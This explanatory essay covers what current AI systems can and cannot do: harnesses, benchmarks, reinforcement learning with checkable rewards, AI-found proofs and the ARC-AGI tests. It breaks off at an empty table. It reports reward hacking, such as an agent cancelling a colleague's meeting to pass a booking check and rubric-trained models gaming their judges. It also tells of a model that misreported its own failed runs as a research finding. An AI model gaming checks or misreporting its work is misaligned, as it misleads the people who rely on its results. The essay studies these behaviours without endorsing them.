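# The limits of current AI systems: specific tasks, novelty, ambiguity, and AI as a technology that enhances others

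## What is claimed about the limits of present AI

Present artificial intelligence (AI) systems still fail at some kinds of work, and succeed at others only when a person checks the result. A common argument holds that AI does very well on specific, well-defined tasks and poorly on anything new or unclear. On this view, AI matters mainly because it makes other technologies, and the people who use them, more effective, and its near-term risks are those of a powerful tool. Critics mostly accept this as a description of AI in some recent year, but dispute how long it can stay true.

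### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A simple office task is enough to explain the technical terms. Someone asks an AI system to "book the usual room for the team meeting".

The core of such a system is a language model. This is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Developers first train it to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function. It takes any finite sequence s of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, for each token t in a fixed vocabulary, the probability p(t | s) that t comes next. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to s and runs the function again. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the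 example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The model should give "deserved" a high probability as the next word and "grapes" a very low one, and training adjusts the connection strengths to move the probabilities that way. Later training relies partly on human workers, who pick the best of several answers.

A language model on its own cannot book anything. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes it as taking in text and producing text. Given the request about the room, a model on its own might write a confirmation of a booking that nobody made.

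The missing part is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its context (the text it receives as input), memory and tools, and runs its actions. Liu gives the usual formula as agent = model + harness. An agent handles the errand in a loop. The model outputs a structured request to search the calendar for past team meetings, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. The last eight meetings took place in Room 4, so the model then outputs a request to reserve that room. The harness sends the request, and the calendar returns an error because somebody else has the room at ten. The loop continues until the model outputs a final message or the harness stops it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed calendars and online forms among the chores the model can take over.

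A claim that AI cannot do something is usually about one model in one harness, and the harness affects results a good deal. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran one small OpenAI model under several harnesses. On a set of long command-line tasks, it succeeded 36.0% of the time under a harness written in code, and 57.3% of the time when a general coding agent received a written version of the same policy as ordinary instructions. The code harness had been tuned for another company's model, which may explain part of the gap. On desktop tasks, the harnesses scored within two points of each other.

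A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A room-booking benchmark might contain 300 requests, each with a simulated calendar and a script that checks whether the right reservation exists at the end. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Scores can be misleading when test questions have leaked into the training data. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which did exceptionally well on programming questions from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

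To write the checking script, somebody also has to decide which room is the usual one. Once they have decided and made sure the calendar shows it, most of the ambiguity is gone. A benchmark score is therefore a better guide to how a system will perform on clear tasks than on unclear ones.

### The argument in five steps

Its supporters put the argument in many ways, but it comes down to this:

1. AI systems excel at specific tasks, where the goal is clear in advance.
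2. They handle novelty poorly. Novelty is the degree to which a problem differs from anything a system met in training.
3. They handle ambiguity poorly. An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings.
4. So AI has its effects mainly through other technologies and through the people who use them.
5. So the near-term risk is mostly misuse, error and the amplification of dangers that already exist.

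In the room example, suppose the team met in Room 4 all spring and has met in Room 7 since September. The instruction is ambiguous because "the usual room" could mean either one. If the calendar has no record of any room, the problem is missing information, because the instruction lacks a fact the agent needs. The task would involve novelty if the company had just installed its own booking software, with rules that appear in no training text.

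The claims about specific tasks, novelty and ambiguity are observations that anyone can test. The claim about effects is an inference from them. If a person has to notice the unusual case and decide what the instruction meant, the system's usefulness depends on that person, and AI looks like an aid. The conclusion about risk applies the same reasoning to harm, which would also depend on what people do with AI, such as a fraudster who uses it to write better letters or a clerk who trusts a wrong answer.

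Neither inference is conclusive. A system that can handle only routine cases could still replace people whose work is routine. An agent with access to a company's accounts can cause a loss through a simple mistake that no person has a chance to catch. This is still an error in the sense of the last step, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of AI as a tool that a person is using.

### The view in 2023 and in 2026

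*Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, is a good early statement of these limits. It drew on national AI strategies, bills, technical literature and an expert roundtable that Chatham House held in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Holland Michel wrote that AI had shown itself capable only of "imitating narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks", and that the systems of the time could not cope with ambiguity and anomalies or adapt to new information. The paper argues that programs that beat people at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft did not prove that AI could succeed in the physical world. Its evidence was the unpredictable errors of language models, the meagre gains from well-known medical programs, and driverless cars that failed in unfamiliar road conditions.

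Holland Michel wanted policymakers to give AI's failures more weight than its successes. The time a fraud-detection program may save an office does not compare with the harm of a wrongful accusation. This conclusion is close to the last step of the argument, but the paper does not reach it by claiming that AI enhances other technologies. Holland Michel objected to the popular comparison of AI with electricity, arguing that it leads governments to spread AI everywhere before anyone has shown the benefits.

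*Artificial intelligence's limited 'intelligence'*, a June 2026 opinion piece by Reza Shahamiri, a lecturer in software engineering at the University of Auckland, shows that the view is still current and covers nearly all the steps in the argument. Shahamiri argues that a language model predicts the next word from learned patterns, so its success depends on familiarity, and it often produces confident falsehoods outside its training data. He says a child can tell cats from dogs after a few examples, while a model needs tens of thousands of pictures. In his view, AI seems more capable than it is because most problems it is given resemble ones in its training data, and because developers attach ordinary software, such as calculators, to do what the model does badly. He concludes that AI is "an amplifier, not a replacement". The danger he describes in most detail is insecure code, which models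 learn from flawed public examples and which engineers have to find and fix.

He argues that AI handles unclear requests poorly, and his evidence is that answers change when users rephrase a question. But rephrasing a question without changing its meaning tests reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed. A test of ambiguity would use a single wording with two possible meanings. The point about calculators is dated, since Liu records that an OpenAI model was already writing olympiad proofs in plain English by July 2025. Crediting the harness instead of the model may be right as a theory of intelligence, but the distinction matters less than it seems to, because an office that hands over its room bookings gets the model and the harness together.

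### Two meanings of "narrow"

A system can be narrow because its makers built it for one task. A chess program, for example, plays chess better than any person but cannot book a room. An older essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences described such systems as "species of narrow AI" that master specific tasks. People also call a general system narrow when it will attempt almost anything but its skill varies sharply from task to task, though "uneven" is a clearer word for this.

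The leading AI systems are no longer limited to single tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句"打磨"，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on the model, says that in a separate project an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder, and more than 1,000 copies of the model worked together for eight days to produce a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. On 20 November the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Liu notes that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step.

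So the argument now has to rest on the unevenness of AI's abilities. They are very uneven, and the usual word for this is "jagged". Mitchell illustrates it with work by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In a problem about someone picking kiwis on three days, for example, they added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. In 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse with such additions, but those models are now old. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), after trying Fable 5.2, that the gaps no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. He judged the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He had it direct a crowd of agents that built 328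 three-dimensional worlds in two days. According to 凤凰网, when he then told it to stop making new worlds and polish the old ones, the agents created a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

Tests on ordinary work show the same pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on regular tasks from their employer, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models under test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with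 newer models, and none met the standard for an employee.

Unevenness by itself does not establish that novelty and ambiguity are the weak points; those claims need separate evidence. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest, while action planning, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. The order was much the same across systems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) identifies a serious weakness in memory, which developers mask by having the model look things up, as the room-booking agent does each time it searches the calendar. Differences between companies' systems can be slight. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored 170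 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The change of meaning also matters in practice. Users often cannot tell what a general model can't do, whereas a chess program's limits are obvious. This is because, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out, a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a general model's good result into a bad one. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if nobody can predict where it will fail.

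### The counterview and the main camps

The counterview is that AI does excel at specific tasks, but the claims about novelty and ambiguity may not stay true for long. If those claims describe the models of a particular year, the conclusions about effects and risk hold only for those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. In an earlier trial at Epoch, in February, AI failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped one task from their set because a model could usually do it in one try. The two trials used different tasks, so they don't establish a trend, but this is the kind of change the counterview predicts. Mollick enjoys the present phase and wonders, "a bit anxiously, how long it will last", a line quoted in Downes (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Even Holland Michel granted in 2023 that AI would someday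 succeed where it was struggling, though he thought nobody could say when.

Some researchers think the limits are built in. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doesn't clearly share this view. He believes that predicting text well forces a network to learn about the world, but he said in late 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

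Another camp focuses less on what is possible in principle than on the gap between tasks and jobs. It includes Mitchell, as well as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who call AI a "normal technology". They point out that a job is more than a list of separate tasks, and that the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional work. They expect AI to have large effects that arrive slowly. Mitchell notes that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, and that there is now a shortage of them.

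The heads of leading AI companies expect AI to overcome its current limits soon. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI will replace 40 percent of human jobs by 2030.

Mathematicians, whose field has changed faster than most, are just as divided. Liu sorts their reactions under half-joking names, several of them from Cixin Liu's science-fiction novels about an approaching alien fleet. "Triumphalists" think AI will hit a ceiling or never get beyond its training data. "Adventists" think doing mathematics by hand is already a waste of time. The "protracted-war school" expects AI to keep improving and looks for what it still does badly, currently exposition, theory-building and real innovation.

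## Why tasks with checkable answers improve fastest

AI improves fastest on tasks whose results a program can easily mark right or wrong, mainly because developers can use the scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, for example, or code that comes with tests. A plan to make a shop profitable isn't checkable in this way, because it may take a year to find out whether the shop makes a profit, and even then nobody can be sure that the plan was the reason.

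### Training on checked answers

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs a large supply of tasks and a checker for each, but no worked solutions. The model produces several attempts at the same task, which differ because the software picks each token partly by chance. A program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's connection strengths to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely before moving on to another task.

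Suppose the model is again asked to book a room, this time with a clear instruction to reserve Room 4 on Tuesday at ten. It makes four attempts. It reserves the room correctly in the first, books Room 7 in the second, picks the wrong day in the third, and outputs a confirmation without booking anything in the fourth. The script scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0.

A widely used version of the method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the formula for an attempt's "advantage":

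A = (score − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only about +0.58, and the failure about −1.73. Rare successes therefore have a large effect on training.

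The same advantage applies to every token in an attempt, so if a successful attempt included a pointless search of last year's calendar, training makes that search more likely too. Over many attempts, such accidents tend to cancel out. The method also limits how far one lucky attempt can change the model. With a limit of 20%, for example, making a successful attempt 30% more likely raises the training objective no more than making it 20% more likely. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy.

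If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *XRPO* (2025) points out that such a group gives no training signal. *VERPO* (2026) uses a variant without the division, which gives an advantage of zero. So the model learns only from tasks that it gets right some of the time.

This makes automatic checking very useful. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of four attempts contains a success about 19% of the time, and a group of 64 does so about 96% of the time. A program can mark 64 attempts at each of thousands of tasks, which no team of experts could do. But when the chance of success is one in a million, even a large group will almost certainly contain nothing to learn from. The method therefore strengthens abilities that the model already shows occasionally. It can still produce large improvements, because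 as the model gets better at moderately hard problems, it starts to succeed occasionally on harder ones.

### What a checker adds after training

A checker also helps when people use the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05 and k = 50, that is about 92%.

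A checker throws away the wrong attempts and leaves the user with the correct one. Without it, the user can't tell which of the 50 answers is correct, and a random pick is right 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Picking the most common answer can help, but only if the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate is too high. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, on the same 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run, four of them in both, for a total of eight different problems. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every problem, the expected total would have been about 11. A model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, and repetition helps most where success depends partly on luck.

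### Mathematics and programming since 2025

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI rounds this to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

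The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems corrected and seven removed in June 2026. Flawed problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. A model that scored 5% solved two or three of the original 48 problems. Even if all of those were among the 29 that Epoch didn't change, the model's score on those 29 would be only about 10%.

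OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If leaked answers had raised its models' scores, the models should do better on those 28. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

Programming contests suit the method just as well, because judges run each program on test data. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder (2025) reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

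FrontierMath and the ICPC use problems that somebody has already solved, and AI systems succeed much less often on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). These problems are as checkable as any in Tier 4, so having a checkable answer isn't enough to make a problem easy.

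A low success rate can still produce many results if someone can recognise the successes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. So OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700.

### Who did what in the November proofs

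The two best-known proofs of November 2026 show different divisions of labour between people and AI.

The statement VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in n, such as n³ or n⁴. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent if the computer may only add and multiply.

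Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n^d equals 2^(d log n), and for any fixed d, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds d log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

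People contributed little to the Anthropic proof beyond the conjecture and the decades of mathematics it rests on. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an unreleased Claude model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n stays about as close to a simple estimate as it would if primes turned up at random. It originally stated that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. AI systems approached the proof in stages. Anthropic describes an early attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October,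 AI had also proved that none of these zeros lies more than 3/8 from the line.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge guided the search for a proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

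Without a checker, hardly anyone could have used the result. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge called the written version an "unreadable travesty of slop". Yet the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof within a day. On 20 November, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, also appeared. Torres notes that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

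When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

### Whether checkable means narrow

A task can be both specific and novel, though the common argument treats the two as opposites. An open conjecture, for example, has an exact goal that nobody knows how to reach. AI has now reached several such goals, so strength on specific tasks no longer implies weakness on everything new.

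The novelty of these proofs is harder to judge. Some look like very skilful combinations of known methods. Fortnow describes the VP ≠ VNP proof as a split into two cases, using a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen. One case needs an argument about matrix rank and the other needs diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither company's proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme that other researchers had developed to attack this question.

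The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks stranger. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes messages in which she said that the AI's argument "invents a completely new bizarre code", a recursive construction unlike those she knew. Most people would readily call the argument new if a graduate student had produced it.

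P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can check solutions to a problem quickly can always find them quickly too. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group in almost no time by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he believes settling the question needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own".

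He may be right, but he admits that experts' forecasts in this area have a poor record. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs, and he did not imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, his co-author Gasarch (2026) recalls a similarly poor forecast from January 2026, when he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years. Aaronson declines to guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP will come next week or much later.

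Riemann, Valiant and others posed these questions, and generations of mathematicians decided that they mattered. No program can check whether a new question is worth asking, so training on tasks with checkable answers doesn't directly reward asking good questions. The planned benchmark ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test invention, but solving open conjectures is weak evidence for or against that ability.

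### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians object to measuring progress by solved problems. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

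The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits their complaint. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true, but almost none know why. Aaronson expects people to need years to distil the ideas. AI has made a solved problem a less reliable sign of understanding. In the past, finding a proof usually meant that at least one person understood it.

Fortnow argues the other side in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), though he was responding to complaints about the poor writing in OpenAI's October papers, not to the declaration. He recalls that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition. He gave up on fully understanding some later landmark proofs, all written by people, and sometimes a much clearer proof appeared years afterwards. He thinks the same can happen now, and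 faster, because stuck readers can ask an AI for help. Moshkovitz did this with the Unique Games paper. She asked GPT-6 Astra for the main claims about one part of the construction, and it gathered them from throughout the text.

This is a good answer to the complaint that AI proofs are unreadable, since unreadable proofs can be a step toward readable ones. It is a weaker answer to the medallists, who object to what companies reward. Lean can certify that a proof is valid, but nobody has a comparable program for judging whether an explanation gets the idea across to a reader, so the training method does less to improve that skill.

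### High scores without the intended result

A checker tests only what its designers specified. If a programming task comes with three tests, a program that stores the three expected answers will pass them all but fail on other inputs. In the room example, the script might check only that Room 4 is reserved at ten, so an agent could pass by cancelling a colleague's meeting to free the room.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and the advantage formula shows why training can make it worse. If one attempt in a group cancels the colleague's meeting and the other three report that the room is taken, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the cancellation gets an advantage of +1.73. This can happen without any intention to cheat if the model finds the shortcut once by chance.

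FrontierMath has a mild form of the problem. It marks final answers, so a model can get credit for a well-informed guess without a proof. Lean closes this gap but leaves others. Gasarch's main worry is that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a proof of a different theorem. Aaronson mentions that errors in Lean's core have in the past allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1.

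The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both dangers. They started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

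Few tasks are checked this carefully. An office that wants an agent to book rooms will not commission two independent tools to confirm that its script checks the right thing. In most work, the rule used for checking is a rough substitute for what people want, and harder training against it will expose the places where the two differ.

### Training on tasks that are hard to check

Most work has no clear-cut automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the usefulness of automatic checking depends on having a verifiable right answer. For tasks without one, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a second language model, the judge, decide how well each attempt meets them.

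A rubric for a letter telling a customer that a delivery will be late might list the new date, the reason, an apology, a contact address and a polite tone. If the judge finds that a letter meets four of these five criteria, the letter scores 0.8. Partial scores give the formula differences to use even when every letter is imperfect. Four such letters may score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, whereas a strict pass mark would give all of them zero. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on subject experts for the criteria used in this kind of training.

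A developer can also train the model that judges answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each request, and a second model, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers. The judge earns a reward when its choice matches the preference recorded in the training data. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also compares answers in pairs, but it makes its rubrics from an explicit set of principles instead of training a scoring function. Both approaches let a program score answers whose quality is a matter of taste, though the scores are only as good as the recorded preferences or the principles.

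Rubrics have produced real but mixed results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone, so rubrics can add something even where checkers exist.

The most worrying evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI researchers. They trained models with one judge and had stronger judges mark the results. Some of the apparent improvement came from the training judge crediting answers for criteria that the stronger judges found they had not met. A better judge reduced this problem but did not remove a second one, which lay in the rubrics themselves. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while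 judges without one preferred the model as it was before training.

The trained model improved mostly at completeness and at including what the rubric listed. Its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and their overall quality fell. The delivery letter shows how this can happen. A letter that politely gives the date, the reason, the apology and the address scores full marks, even if the reason is invented and the letter runs to three pages. The rubric's author could add criteria for honesty and length, but training would then reward whatever faults the longer list still missed.

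A rubric works best when its author can say in advance what a good answer contains, which is easier for a routine letter than for a business strategy. Training a model to ask about unclear instructions is difficult for a similar reason, because someone has to decide which questions were worth asking.

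## How AI systems handle unfamiliar problems

Developers can train a model to score higher on almost any kind of task for which they can produce and check many examples. A high score then shows how much skill the training produced, but not how well the model would handle a kind of task it wasn't trained on. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this distinction. He also designed the ARC-AGI series of tests around it, which now provides much of the evidence on how AI systems handle novelty.

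### Skill and the efficiency of learning

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", or how quickly a system learns something new. Suppose an office installs new room-booking software and two clerks become equally good at using it, one after three attempts and the other after two hundred. On Chollet's definition, the quicker learner has shown more intelligence, but a test of skill alone would score them the same. Such a test is even less informative about a machine's intelligence, because a developer can increase the machine's skill by adding training data.

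Chollet therefore wanted tasks that nobody could practise for. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as "keep only the largest shape and turn it red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the tests, explains that each task is unique, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The tasks require no schooling, only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds per task.

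Language models did badly for years on ARC-AGI, François Chollet's test of how well AI systems solve unfamiliar problems. Scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to work through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing.

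ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps, which take people about five minutes to work out. ARC Prize (2025) kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. The winner of that year's competition, which is for systems that run offline, scored 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A computer can check the answers to grid puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of this type would be unfamiliar. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses those codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This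 suggests that the format was well represented in the training data, though it doesn't prove that Google trained for the test on purpose.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and picks an action. The actions are five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, and each game allows some of these. The game waits for the player, so quick reactions don't matter. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not the rules or what counts as winning.

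The test covers four abilities, and one of its games, tu93, illustrates them all. The game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a newcomer sees only coloured cells. Exploration means pressing keys to find out which cells move. Modelling means working out rules that predict the next frame, perhaps that a patrol turns back at a wall. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being given a target. Planning and execution means choosing a route past the patrols and changing it if a guard does something unexpected.

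ARC Prize tried to make each game new. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and these use many mechanics that the 25 public games lack. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

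The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. ARC Prize sets h to the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even.

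Suppose five people complete the fourth level of a game in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30. An AI that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)², or about 56%. It would score 25% with 60 actions and 4% with 150, the most that ARC Prize normally allows on such a level.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If the AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 0.5625 on the fourth by taking 40 actions, and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.5625) / 15, or 55%. The total score is the average over all games. An AI can earn a little extra credit on a level by beating the baseline, but this credit is capped so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

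A score of 100% is above average human performance, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games total 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

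### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best model scored about 0.5%. In November another model scored 100%, but with a different harness. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model keeps. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features a company built for its own models. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

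| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
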